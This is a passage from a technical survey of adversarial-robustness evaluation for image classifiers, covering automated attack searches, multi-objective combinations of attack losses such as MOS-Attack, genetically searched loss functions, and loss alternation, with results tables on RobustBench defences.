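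Mao and colleagues describe their attack as six times faster than AutoAttack, based on 800 gradient evaluations against 4,850. That ratio depends on what is counted. With Croce and Hein's settings, the three white-box attacks in AutoAttack take 1,900 steps, and most of the rest of the 4,850 are Square Attack's queries, which need no gradients. The comparison also leaves out the three GPU-days spent searching for the attack sequence. An evaluator can spread that time over many classifiers by reusing the sequence, and a separate search for every classifier lowered accuracy by only another 0.09 points on average.

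The search helped less in the strict targeted setting, where the classifier must output one chosen class. On three defences, PGD succeeded between 6% and 11% of the time, and the search raised that rate by 0.15 to 0.25 percentage points. The sequences it found used cross-entropy more often than the margin loss, and they used fewer random starting points.

Later studies reused the idea. *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (2022) adds a local search to NSGA-II. To save time, it scores candidates roughly at first and uses the whole data set only in a second stage. *OASIS* (2026) applies the same kind of search to attacks on text classifiers.

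### Searching for a new attack on each defence

AutoAE and Composite Adversarial Attacks both choose from finished attacks. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) instead search over the parts of attacks, and run a new search for each defence. Their search space has three components.

The first is the attack algorithm and its settings. The algorithms are PGD, APGD, FAB, Square Attack and four others, and the settings include random starts, repetition and averaging over a classifier's randomness. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept old and weak attacks in the pool. A weak attack worked against one defence that tries to detect adversarial images, because the detector didn't flag it.

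The second component is the loss. It can be targeted or untargeted, and a targeted loss can use the $n$ most probable wrong classes. The available formulas include cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR, and the loss can use either logits or probabilities. The space therefore includes the margin between two probabilities, which Xie and colleagues later used as the basis for PMA. Other options include trying to give the image the same logits or internal features as a real image of the target class.

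The search's third component changes the network itself. Some defences include a layer that blocks or distorts gradients. The search can remove such a layer if its input and output have the same size, or keep it and use a smooth approximation of it when computing gradients. It then attacks the altered network but counts a success only if the original network also mislabels the image.

The algorithm works as follows:

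1. Try the possible changes to the network with APGD on cross-entropy, and keep the one that gives the strongest attack on the original classifier.
2. Remove the images that the attacks chosen so far have broken, and take a small sample of the rest.
3. Test a fixed number of candidate attacks on the sample. After each test, a statistical model uses the results so far to suggest promising settings for the next one.
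4. Keep the best quarter of the candidates, double the sample and test them again, until one is left.
5. Add that attack to the list and return to step 2, until the list has the desired length.

Each new attack has to succeed on images that the earlier ones missed, so the search, like AutoAE, favours complementary attacks. It tests most candidates on only a few images to reduce computation. Many candidates therefore succeed on the same number of images, and the search uses cross-entropy to break these ties.

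Yao and colleagues tested the attacks found in this way on 24 defences. On ten, the attacks produced between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other fourteen they were about as strong or slightly stronger. These gains are far larger than the tenths of a point that Composite Adversarial Attacks gained on CIFAR-10. One reason is that Yao and colleagues included many unusual defences. Their search can also change the network, which lets it get around obstacles that no combination of ordinary attacks removes.

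Yao and colleagues named their tool Adaptive AutoAttack, or A³. Ye Liu and colleagues (2022) gave almost the same name, Adaptive Auto Attack, and the same abbreviation to a different method. A union such as AutoAttack stops attacking an image only when an attack succeeds, so it spends the most steps on images that no attack breaks. To save computation, Liu's method uses statistics collected during the attack to find and abandon images that are unlikely to break, which frees steps for the others. An abandoned image counts as robust, so abandoning one too early can only make the attack look weaker.

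Ye Liu and colleagues report that their attack achieved lower robust accuracy than existing methods on every one of nearly 50 defences, with about a tenth of the iterations on average. They also won a 2021 white-box attack competition with 1,681 teams. Their approach doesn't specify which loss the attack uses on the remaining images, so it could be combined with a search over losses.

### A study of 576 attacks

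In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley and colleagues split known attacks into interchangeable parts, such as the loss and the optimiser, and recombined them into 576 attacks. None of these was the strongest at every budget, and which attacks did well depended on the data, the model and the threat model. Without this variation, there would be little need for unions or searches.

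To compare the attacks, they defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which for each budget takes the adversarial examples from whichever of the 576 attacks lowers accuracy most. The model's accuracy under this ensemble, plotted against the budget, forms a curve that no single attack's curve can fall below. They then ranked every attack by the area between its curve and this one, which favours attacks that do fairly well at all budgets over those that excel at only one.

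The Pareto Ensemble Attack curve bounds only the attacks in the study, so a new attack can lower it, and the true robustness may be well below it. The method also seems to use one attack for all images at each budget. A union of the same attacks uses the best attack for each image, so its robust accuracy at that budget would be the same or lower. In the ten-image example, using one attack for all images would give a robust accuracy of 40%, while the union of all three gives 20%.

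### Do searched attacks work on other models?

A search may find a combination that works well on the classifier it ran on but on few others. This does little harm if the evaluator searches on the classifier under test, because every success is still a real adversarial example. However, it can make comparisons unfair, because a defence subjected to a longer search will look weaker than one that faced only a standard attack. If the evaluator reuses a combination found on another classifier and it works poorly on the new one, the attack will miss adversarial examples and the evaluator will overestimate robustness.

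Mao and colleagues tested this second case. They searched for a sequence on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifier for CIFAR-10 and applied it to three other architectures on the same data and to ResNet-50 classifiers for three other data sets. For comparison, they also ran a new search on each target. The last two columns show how many points lower than AutoAttack each attack brought robust accuracy:

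| Target | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Gain of transferred sequence (points) | Gain of new search (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 42.41 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| DenseNet | 50.27 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Inception | 48.12 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.36 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| MNIST | 88.61 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.84 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

On every target, the transferred sequence achieved at least two thirds of the gain of a new search, so it evidently wasn't fitted to one architecture or data set. But the test covers only one kind of defence, because all six targets use standard adversarial training, like the classifier used for the search. The results on seven CIFAR-10 defences are better evidence of transfer between defences, because some of them work differently. JEM, for example, also trains the classifier as a generative model. Mao and colleagues still warn that such transfer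 isn't guaranteed, and recommend a pool of strong and diverse attacks.

AutoAE succeeded on 45 defences in a much larger test of transfer, which included CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers although the search used only CIFAR-10. However, those defences came from the top of a leaderboard that ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack. A defence that only hides its gradients usually loses most of its apparent robustness under AutoAttack and so doesn't reach the top. The test therefore shows that a searched union transfers well among defences that have already survived a good attack, but it is weaker evidence about new defences.

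A fixed combination of attacks is most likely to fail on unusual defences. AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples on ten of the 24 defences that Yao and colleagues studied, and AutoAE draws on the same attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) go further, concluding that attacks designed for a particular defence cannot be automated because each defence requires its own careful analysis. They broke 13 published defences by hand, although the developers of each had tried to include such attacks in their own tests, and no single strategy would have defeated all 13.

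Yao and colleagues answer only part of this objection. Their search automates choosing and tuning known components, which is much of the tedious work, but they agree that people still have to invent new ones. A search can't find an attack that its components don't allow. For example, some classifiers with extra "dummy" classes defeat AutoAttack because a successful attack has to meet a condition that none of AutoAttack's four losses includes.

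## Optimising several losses at the same time

A union of attacks runs each loss separately, so using eight losses requires eight full runs. An attacker can instead combine the losses into one objective and follow its gradient in a single run. This saves most of the computation, because all the losses are functions of the same logits, and one forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient of any combination. However, unlike a union, the combined attack is not guaranteed to be at least as strong as each loss alone.

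### The weighted sum

The simplest combination multiplies each of $m$ losses by a fixed weight and adds the results:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i L_i, \qquad \nabla_x L = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \nabla_x L_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Suppose the attacker adds cross-entropy (CE) with weight $w$ and the margin loss with weight $1-w$. If $r$ is the runner-up, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = w\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x(z_i - z_y) + (1-w)\,\nabla_x(z_r - z_y).$$

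Adding CE and the margin loss together is another way to divide the weight among the wrong classes. For the cat picture with logits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, an equal sum of the two losses gives dog about 90% of that weight, compared with 64% under CE alone and 100% under the margin loss alone.

Equal weights don't give the two losses equal influence. For the cat picture, the coefficients in CE's gradient add up to 0.36 and the margin loss has a coefficient of 1, so the margin loss counts almost three times as much. If the classifier multiplies its logits by ten, CE's coefficients add up to only 0.00005, so the attack in practice follows only the margin loss. The attacker can divide each gradient by its length before adding them, but then a near-zero gradient, which may be mostly rounding error, counts as much as a reliable one. Attackers can also learn the weights. *DASH* (2026) describes a combination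 of several base attacks whose learned weights differ from stage to stage.

### When the gradients disagree

Two gradients that point in opposite directions partly cancel. In the three-class example, only class 2 can win, and the attack has to move $d$ from 0 to near −1. At $d = 0$, CE has a slope of −0.10 and the margin loss a slope of +0.4, so the slope of the sum is

$$-0.10\,w + 0.4\,(1-w).$$

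The attack needs a negative slope to succeed, and the slope is negative only if CE has more than about 80% of the weight. With equal weights, the slope is +0.15, and the attack moves to $d = 1$ and fails. From a random starting point, the equally weighted sum succeeds 39% of the time, no better than the margin loss alone, while CE alone succeeds 72% of the time.

In the other artificial example, where eight wrong classes can never win, CE points the wrong way and the margin loss points the right way, so CE must have less than about 84% of the weight. A CE weight of 82% would therefore work in both examples, but an attacker couldn't know this in advance. If the first classifier multiplied its logits by ten, both losses would point the wrong way at $d = 0$, and no weight would work.

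The multiple gradient descent algorithm chooses the weights at each step instead of fixing them. It looks for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Few for Many*). A small enough step along this gradient improves every loss at once, unless the gradient is zero. In that case no direction improves them all, and the algorithm stops. In the three-class example, a CE weight of about 80% makes the two slopes cancel at $d = 0$, so the algorithm would never leave the original image and the attack would fail. It would also stop at any other $d$ between about −0.21 and 0.44, which is a third of the allowed range.

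### Pareto optimality and the Tchebycheff form

Multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several goals, has terms for such trade-offs. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every loss and higher on at least one. An image is Pareto optimal if no allowed image dominates it. The loss values of all Pareto-optimal images form the Pareto front.

A weighted sum can miss part of the Pareto front. Suppose an attacker wants to maximise two losses and has three candidate images, A, B and C, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). All three are Pareto optimal. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, A scores $w$, B scores $1-w$ and C always scores 0.4. Either A or B scores at least 0.5, so C never has the highest score, whatever the weights. Geometrically, C lies in a dent in the front, so a straight line moving in from outside reaches A or B before C.

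The Tchebycheff form can select C. It compares each loss $f_i$ with an ideal value $u_i$, the highest that loss can reach or slightly more, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_{x' \in S}\;\max_{1\le i\le m}\; w_i\,\big(u_i - f_i(x')\big).$$

With ideal values of 1 and equal weights of 0.5, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A and B but 0.3 for C. With suitable weights, minimising the largest weighted shortfall can reach every image for which no other image is higher on all the losses. In practice, the weighted sum isn't necessarily worse. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which a well-tuned weighted sum beat many adaptive gradient methods at training one network for several tasks.

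This theory describes what a perfect optimiser would find, but attacks often fail because of the search. In the three-class example, both CE and the margin loss are highest at $d = -1$, so it is the only Pareto-optimal point and any weighted sum of the two losses has its global maximum there. An attack that starts at $d = 0$ and uses the equally weighted sum still fails because its gradient steps lead away from that maximum.

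### From many losses to a few perturbations

*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses the Tchebycheff form in a "multi-objective set-based attack". Covering a whole Pareto front would take far too many images, because the number grows like $k^{m-1}$ for $m$ losses and $k$ points per dimension. With eight losses and ten points per dimension, it is ten million. Guo and colleagues therefore optimise a small set of $K$ perturbations, $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_K$, together. Each loss needs a high value on only one of them, an idea they take from Lin and colleagues.

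Let $f_i(\delta_k)$ be the value of loss $i$ on the image with perturbation $\delta_k$. If all the losses have the same weight and the same ideal value, minimising the largest shortfall is the same as maximising the smallest loss. The objective for the set is then

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K}\;\min_{1\le i\le m}\;\max_{1\le k\le K}\; f_i(\delta_k).$$

(The intermediate formulas in the paper maximise the distance from the ideal values, which would push the losses the wrong way. The final objective avoids this because Guo and colleagues set the ideal values to zero and drop the absolute value signs.)

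Suppose two perturbations give three losses the values (3, 0.5, 2) and (1, 2, 0), respectively. The best values for the three losses are 3, 2 and 2, so the objective is 2. With $K = 1$, the same perturbation has to be used for every loss. With $K = m$, each loss can have its own perturbation, much as in a union of separate attacks.

The maximum and minimum have kinks where the leading term changes, which can make gradient steps oscillate. Guo and colleagues replace them with smooth versions:

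$$\max_j x_j \approx \mu\log\sum_j e^{x_j/\mu}, \qquad \min_j x_j \approx -\mu\log\sum_j e^{-x_j/\mu}.$$

For the values 1 and 2 with $\mu = 1$, these give 2.31 and 0.69. The error is at most $\mu$ times the logarithm of the number of values, so a smaller $\mu$ gives a closer approximation. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) analyses the same smoothing for a single solution. CE also equals the smooth maximum of all the logits, with $\mu = 1$, minus the true logit.

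Substituting both approximations gives the objective of MOS-Attack:

$$g(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K) = -\mu\log\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu}\Big)^{-1}.$$

Guo and colleagues maximise it with Auto-PGD (APGD), projecting each perturbation back into the allowed set separately. All $K$ perturbations share one step size, so when APGD halves it at a checkpoint, they all move more slowly. Guo and colleagues call the method parameter-free because it needs no weights for the losses, although the attacker still has to choose $K$ and $\mu$.

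### How the objective weights the losses

With one perturbation, the objective simplifies to $-\mu\log\sum_i e^{-f_i/\mu}$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla g = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i \nabla f_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\mu}}.$$

This is a weighted sum whose weights change at every step. The lowest loss gets the most weight. Losses of 1 and 2 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 with $\mu = 1$, and the lower loss gets a weight of more than 0.999 with $\mu = 0.1$.

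With several perturbations, the weight of loss $i$ depends on its best value in the set, and the attack then divides that weight among the perturbations:

$$\nabla_{\delta_k} g = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\, b_{ik}\, \nabla f_i(\delta_k), \qquad b_{ik} = \frac{e^{f_i(\delta_k)/\mu}}{\sum_{l} e^{f_i(\delta_l)/\mu}}.$$

Here $a_i$ uses the smooth maximum over the set of perturbations in place of $f_i$. The perturbation that already does best on a loss gets the largest share of that loss's weight, so the perturbations can specialise. They need different starting points, because identical perturbations would get identical gradients and stay identical.

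In the three-class example, this weighting doesn't help. At $d = 0$, CE is 0.72 and the margin loss is −0.5. With $\mu = 1$, CE gets 23% of the weight and the margin loss 77%, so the attack moves right and fails. Two perturbations that start near $d = 0$ have nearly equal shares, and both move right. A union that includes one run with CE would have succeeded from the same point.

Favouring the lowest loss makes sense when each loss represents a separate requirement, such as fooling a different classifier with the same image. Here all the losses are proxies for the same event, a wrong label, so there is less reason to require each of them to be high.

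The weights also depend on the scale of the losses. Guo and colleagues use eight losses: the three standard untargeted losses, boosted cross-entropy, and four formulas that Xia, Li and Li (2021) found by computer search in *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search*. In the table below, $p_r$ is the runner-up's probability, $\sigma$ is the softmax function, and $q$ is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Products and squares in the last two formulas apply class by class, and the loss is the sum over classes. The last two columns give each loss's value for the cat picture and its resulting weight with one perturbation and $\mu = 1$.

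| Loss | Formula | Value | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE | $-\log p_y$ | 0.45 | 8 |
| Margin loss | $z_r - z_y$ | −1 | 35 |
| DLR | margin loss divided by $z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}$ | −0.5 | 21 |
| Boosted CE | $-\log p_y - \log(1-p_r)$ | 0.72 | 6 |
| Searched loss 1 | $\sum_i \exp(10\,p_i/\max_j p_j)$ | 22,073 | 0 |
| Searched loss 2 | $\exp(-\max\sigma(z + 2\sigma(5z)))$ | 0.40 | 9 |
| Searched loss 3 | $\sigma(-\sigma(2e^{z}z))\,(\sigma(2z) + 2q)$ | 0.27 | 10 |
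| Searched loss 4 | $(\sigma(\sigma(2z) + z - q) - q)^2$ | 0.26 | 10 |

The margin loss and DLR are negative until the label changes, so they get over half the weight even if they are no further from their maxima than the other losses. Multiplying the logits by ten lowers the margin loss to −10 and raises its weight above 99.9%.

Searched loss 1 has the opposite problem. The class with the highest probability always contributes $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, so the loss never falls below that. Its weight is then far too small for a computer to represent, so the attack with eight losses in effect optimises seven. Rescaling each loss to a common range would prevent this. Guo and colleagues do so when they analyse finished attacks, but not in their formula for the attack itself.

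### Results on 17 classifiers

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 17 RobustBench models, using all 10,000 test images for the 12 CIFAR-10 models and 5,000 images for the five ImageNet models. They call the version with eight losses MOS-8. For comparison, they ran APGD once with each of the eight losses and combined the results. They also ran APGD with CE alone, using five restarts. Every run had 50 steps.

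They report attack success rates, which include images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. On the first CIFAR-10 model, for example, MOS-8 with one perturbation had a success rate of 42.59%, which means a robust accuracy of 57.41%. Six of the 17 results, in per cent:

| Classifier | APGD, CE, 5 restarts | Eight separate losses | MOS-8, $K=1$ | MOS-8, $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade, PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 39.28 | 42.78 | 42.59 | 42.77 |
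| Chen, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 45.95 | 48.04 | 48.09 | 48.14 |
| Sehwag, WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 36.96 | 39.36 | 38.97 | 39.38 |
| Gowal 2021, WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 31.62 | 33.50 | 33.33 | 33.51 |
| Salman, ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.74 | 74.38 | 74.24 | 74.52 |
| Engstrom, ResNet-50, ImageNet | 67.82 | 70.12 | 69.86 | 69.92 |
| *Steps per image* | *250* | *400* | *50* | *250* |

MOS-8 with five perturbations beat the eight separate losses on eight of the 12 CIFAR-10 models and two of the five ImageNet models. The differences are tiny, at most 0.10 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 on ImageNet. Over all 12 CIFAR-10 models, MOS-8's advantage totals 28 images out of 120,000. In the published table, MOS-8 has an average rank of 1.33 on CIFAR-10 and 1.60 on ImageNet, while the separate losses have 1.67 and 1.40.

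The attack's main strength is its efficiency. With one perturbation, it uses an eighth as many steps as the separate attacks. Its success rate is slightly higher than theirs on Chen's classifier and at most half a percentage point lower on any other model.

The comparison with another attack, ACG-CW, is less certain. ACG-CW maximises the margin loss with a conjugate gradient method, which builds each direction partly from the previous ones. In the published table, MOS-8 with five perturbations beats ACG-CW on all 17 models. In an earlier version of the paper, Guo and colleagues quoted higher figures for ACG-CW from runs of 100 steps, which put it ahead of MOS-8 on three CIFAR-10 models. The published text still reports those three wins, along with average ranks that don't match the published table.

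It is also unclear how much of the gain from five perturbations comes from specialisation. On CIFAR-10, going from one perturbation to five raised the success rate by 0.24 points on average, but going from one run to five with plain APGD and CE raised it by 0.17 points just by trying more starting points. The paper doesn't include the natural comparison, five independent restarts of MOS-8 with $K = 1$.

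Guo and colleagues also ran each loss with five restarts, or 40 runs per image. They treated the combined success rate as an estimate of the best that the set-based attack could achieve. MOS-8 with eight perturbations came within 0.08 to 0.34 points of this estimate on the 12 CIFAR-10 models, using 400 steps instead of 2,000.

### Which losses agree

Guo and colleagues examined the finished perturbations to find out which losses rise together. Their method, which they call pattern mining, has three steps:

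1. **Rescale.** Bring the values of each loss to a common range.
2. **Select.** Find a small number of perturbations that together keep the best value of every loss. An exact search would have to try every subset, so the program gives each perturbation a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers by gradient steps with a penalty on their sum, and keeps the perturbations whose number exceeds 0.85.
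3. **List the losses.** For each selected perturbation, record the losses on which it reaches more than 75% of the best value in the set.

Suppose the best value of each loss is 1. A perturbation that scores 0.9 on CE, 0.8 on the margin loss and less than 0.75 on all the others has the pattern "CE and margin loss".

On CIFAR-10, 61.3% of the adversarial examples served all eight losses, compared with 57.8% on ImageNet. Guo and colleagues conclude that the losses conflict little, which would explain why one perturbation does nearly as well as five. But the same finding suggests that combining the losses adds little. The analysis also covers only finished perturbations, so it can't detect conflicts during optimisation. In the three-class example, CE and the margin loss agree completely at $d = -1$ but point in opposite directions at $d = 0$.

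The next most common patterns separate searched losses 1 and 2 from the other six. This may be because only these two formulas don't use the true label. Both losses rise as the leading class's lead shrinks, whichever class that is. While the classifier is right, the leading class is the true class, so raising these losses brings the image closer to an error, as raising CE does. Once a wrong class is far ahead, CE is high but searched losses 1 and 2 are low again. Much of the disagreement may therefore arise only after the attack has succeeded, when it no longer matters.

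### Where the searched losses came from

Xia and colleagues used genetic programming to design losses for robustness tests. This method treats each formula as a tree of operations and improves a population of trees by recombining and altering them. The inputs were the logits, the vector $q$ and the constants 0 and 1. The 12 operations included addition, multiplication, exponentials, logarithms, maximum and softmax.

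The search started with 100 random formulas and ran for 50 generations. To score a formula, the program ran ten-step PGD with the formula as its loss on 1,000 images and measured the share that the classifier got wrong. A formula that produced invalid numbers scored zero. The program held tournaments of three formulas each and used the winners to produce the next generation.

Xia and colleagues searched for a loss on each of ten adversarially trained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, then tested the best one for each model on the full test set with 100 steps. On every model it was stronger than CE, the margin loss and DLR, by about 0.2 to 1.6 points. But a single search isn't reliable, since when they repeated the search 15 times on each of six models, only 8 to 12 of the 15 runs found a loss that beat the best standard one.

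They simplified the best formulas into five readable losses and tested these on seven CIFAR-10 models that the search had not used. Guo and colleagues adopted four of the five, leaving out one that Xia and colleagues had ranked among the three strongest. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of the models, using PGD with 100 steps and one loss at a time:

| Classifier | CE | Margin loss | Searched loss 2 | Searched loss 3 | Searched loss 4 |
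|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019 | 51.85 | 52.40 | 50.11 | 50.42 | 50.18 |
| Hendrycks2019 | 57.25 | 56.54 | 55.20 | 55.21 | 55.22 |
| Rice2020 | 57.01 | 55.38 | 53.87 | 53.81 | 53.90 |
| Wang2019 | 61.81 | 58.30 | 57.54 | 57.30 | 57.80 |
| Wong2020 | 46.01 | 45.96 | 43.65 | 43.73 | 43.76 |

Each searched loss on its own was stronger than both CE and the margin loss on all five models. The losses also worked at perturbation limits of 10/255 and 12/255, although the search had used 8/255. On the seven unseen models, only 3 of the 210 results with searched losses were worse than those with the standard losses.

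To explain this, Xia and colleagues plotted several losses around images that were misclassified only when the attack used a searched loss. In some cases, CE was highest at points that the classifier still labelled correctly. In others, the standard loss was highest at a misclassified point, but the attack didn't reach it. The plots cover selected images on one classifier, so they illustrate both kinds of failure but don't show how common each is.

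The formula of searched loss 2 suggests a more specific reason. While the classifier is still right, the gradient of this loss is also a weighted sum of the targeted gradients. For the cat picture, dog gets 68% of the weight, close to the 64% it gets under CE. If the cat and dog logits are tied at 3 and the others stay at 2, 1 and 0, dog gets 97%, while CE still gives it 64%. Like the probability margin loss of Xie and colleagues, searched loss 2 therefore shifts weight to the runner-up as the image approaches the decision boundary.

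### Does the combination help, or the losses in it?

After the pattern mining, Guo and colleagues built a smaller attack from searched losses 2, 3 and 4 and compared it with one built from CE, the margin loss and DLR. They tested both on four of the 17 models. All the attacks in this table use a single perturbation and 50 steps, and the figures are success rates in per cent:

| Classifier | CE alone | CE, margin loss and DLR | Searched losses 2–4 | All eight losses |
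|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2021, CIFAR-10 | 31.43 | 31.19 | 33.51 | 33.33 |
| Gowal 2020, CIFAR-10 | 31.89 | 31.63 | 33.91 | 33.72 |
| Rebuffi 2021, CIFAR-10 | 30.45 | 30.23 | 33.03 | 32.79 |
| Salman, WideResNet-50-2, ImageNet | 59.02 | 58.82 | 60.86 | 60.76 |

Combining the three standard losses made the attack slightly weaker than CE alone on all four models. Replacing them with three searched losses raised the success rate by 2.04 to 2.80 points. Adding the other five losses to the searched ones lowered it by 0.10 to 0.24 points. The last three columns use the same method of combination, so the large differences come from the choice of losses.

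Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller attack's success to the patterns they found, since its losses come from both groups. But they also replaced every standard loss with a searched one, and the results of Xia and colleagues show that searched losses are stronger individually. A combination of CE and searched loss 2, for example, would have covered both groups while keeping a standard loss.

The most useful comparison would be APGD with one searched loss on the same models. For each of the 17 models, Guo and colleagues name the single loss with the highest success rate, but they do not report that rate separately. The best loss is always a searched one, and on eight of the 12 CIFAR-10 models it is searched loss 3. Their description of the eight separate attacks leaves some doubt about whether the reported figure combines the attacks image by image or is the result of the best one. If it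 is the result of the best one, a single searched loss with one run of 50 steps matches MOS-8 with five perturbations to within 0.2 points.

Combining CE, the margin loss and DLR gave a poor result when the attack weighted them all at every step. But Antoniou and colleagues found that CE strengthens attacks with the margin loss or DLR when the attack uses the losses one after another.

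## Switching losses during one attack

Loss alternation applies several losses one after another to the same perturbation. Antoniou and colleagues divide a run of $T$ gradient steps into equal stages and give each stage its own loss. With two losses, the attack maximises

$$L(x', y) = \begin{cases} L_1(x', y) & \text{in steps } 0 \le k < T/2, \\ L_2(x', y) & \text{in steps } T/2 \le k < T. \end{cases}$$

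Each stage starts from the previous stage's final image, whereas each attack in a union would start from the original image or a random point. The attack takes $T$ steps in total however many losses there are, so adding a loss shortens the stages.

### Why the order can matter

In the three-class example, only class 2 can win, and only if the attack brings $d$ below −0.8. From $d = 0$, cross-entropy (CE) decreases $d$, while the margin loss increases it. If CE comes first, the attack reaches $d = -1$ and succeeds. A shorter CE stage is also enough if it brings $d$ below −0.21, because class 2 is then the runner-up and the margin loss also decreases $d$.

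If the margin loss comes first, the attack is at $d = 1$ when the loss changes. Class 1 has a probability of 0.44 there and class 2 only 0.08, so the slope of CE is

$$0.437 \times 0.4 - 0.080 = +0.095,$$

and the attack stays at $d = 1$. A shorter margin stage would do less harm, since CE turns back from any point below $d = 0.44$.

The example in which eight wrong classes can never win gives the opposite result. The margin loss moves the attack from $d = 0$ to $d = -1$, where it succeeds, so the loss used next doesn't matter. CE moves the attack to $d = 1$, where one of the eight classes is the runner-up, and the margin loss then keeps it there. No fixed order works in both examples, but a union that runs each loss separately from $d = 0$ does.

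Antoniou and colleagues illustrate alternation with a three-class linear classifier that takes two numbers as input. With the margin loss, the attack jumps to a point on the edge of the allowed disc and stays there for 25 steps. After switching to CE, it moves along the edge and reaches a point that the classifier mislabels. With the weights and input they print, the nearest decision boundary is 0.50 away, so no attack could succeed within their stated limit of 0.4. With a limit of 0.6, the attack behaves as they describe. The example uses the margin loss first, which was the weaker order on real classifiers.

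### Results on 25 classifiers

Antoniou and colleagues tested alternation on the same 25 RobustBench models as the single losses, again with 100 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ from the original image and no restarts. CE followed by the margin loss or by the difference of logits ratio (DLR) was stronger than either of its two losses alone on every model. The table gives the average reduction in robust accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from the results for each model:

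| Data set (models) | CE then margin, compared with the better of the two | CE then DLR, compared with the better of the two | CE then DLR, compared with the best of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (15) | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.09 |
| CIFAR-100 (6) | 0.84 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet (4) | 2.09 | 2.30 | 2.12 |

Antoniou and colleagues compare each pair with its own two losses, as in the first two columns of results. This overstates the gain from the pair with DLR, because DLR alone is weaker than the margin loss. Compared with the best of all three losses, the two pairs gain almost the same amount. Using all three losses for a third of the steps each gives gains of 1.09, 0.86 and 2.11 points, so the third loss adds practically nothing.

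Switching from the margin loss to DLR changed robust accuracy by at most 0.06 points in either direction. Both losses promote the runner-up class, so the second stage mostly continues the first stage's search. Switching therefore helps only if the two losses favour different directions.

On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, Antoniou and colleagues also tested the reverse order. Starting with CE was better than starting with the margin loss on every model, by 0.40 points on average, but the weaker order still beat both single losses on every model, by an average of 0.65 points. Starting with CE probably works better because CE divides its weight among all the wrong classes, while the margin loss uses only one. The attack can first move toward a class that is not yet the runner-up, and the margin loss then concentrates on whichever class has come closest. The probability margin loss of Xie and colleagues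 makes the same shift gradually within a single formula.

The three-loss attack also beat untargeted versions of AutoAttack's three white-box components on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. With 100 steps per attack, it lowered robust accuracy by 0.11 to 1.08 points more than the best of the three did, although it used plain PGD with a fixed step size. This isn't a comparison with the full AutoAttack, which uses targeted versions of two of these components.

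### Union, weighted sum and alternation at equal cost

Antoniou and colleagues compared three ways of combining CE and the margin loss, using 100 steps in total. The union ran each loss for 50 steps from the original image and counted as a success if either run succeeded. The weighted sum used both losses for all 100 steps, with three quarters of the weight on one of them. Alternation used CE for 50 steps and then the margin loss for 50. The last two columns show results for each loss alone with 100 steps, and all figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

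| Model | Alternation | Union | Sum, mostly margin | Sum, mostly CE | Margin | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 50.29 | 50.75 | 52.30 | 51.59 | 52.59 | 52.24 |
| Carmon2019Unlabeled | 60.00 | 60.18 | 60.85 | 60.97 | 60.86 | 62.09 |
| Hendrycks2019Using | 55.41 | 55.52 | 56.36 | 56.10 | 56.61 | 57.38 |
| Zhang2019You | 45.33 | 45.56 | 47.19 | 46.37 | 47.44 | 46.28 |
| Zhang2019Theoretically | 53.45 | 53.68 | 54.18 | 54.34 | 54.21 | 55.47 |
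| Wu2020Adversarial | 56.47 | 56.66 | 57.00 | 57.46 | 56.93 | 59.05 |
| Sehwag2021Proxy_R18 | 56.06 | 56.37 | 57.10 | 57.22 | 57.22 | 58.68 |
| Andriushchenko2020Understanding | 44.56 | 44.81 | 46.17 | 45.78 | 46.62 | 47.14 |
| Dai2021Parameterizing | 61.80 | 62.17 | 63.15 | 62.89 | 63.23 | 63.98 |
| Gowal2021Improving | 63.86 | 64.20 | 65.00 | 64.72 | 65.20 | 65.79 |
| Huang2021Exploring_ema | 63.09 | 63.35 | 64.09 | 64.01 | 64.15 | 64.95 |
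| Zhang2020Geometry | 59.78 | 60.14 | 60.86 | 63.88 | 60.40 | 66.67 |
| Rade2021Helper_R18_extra | 57.77 | 58.14 | 58.49 | 59.14 | 58.51 | 61.48 |
| Addepalli2021Towards_RN18 | 51.45 | 51.78 | 51.96 | 53.23 | 51.88 | 56.00 |
| Sehwag2020Hydra | 57.66 | 57.85 | 58.41 | 58.59 | 58.41 | 59.86 |
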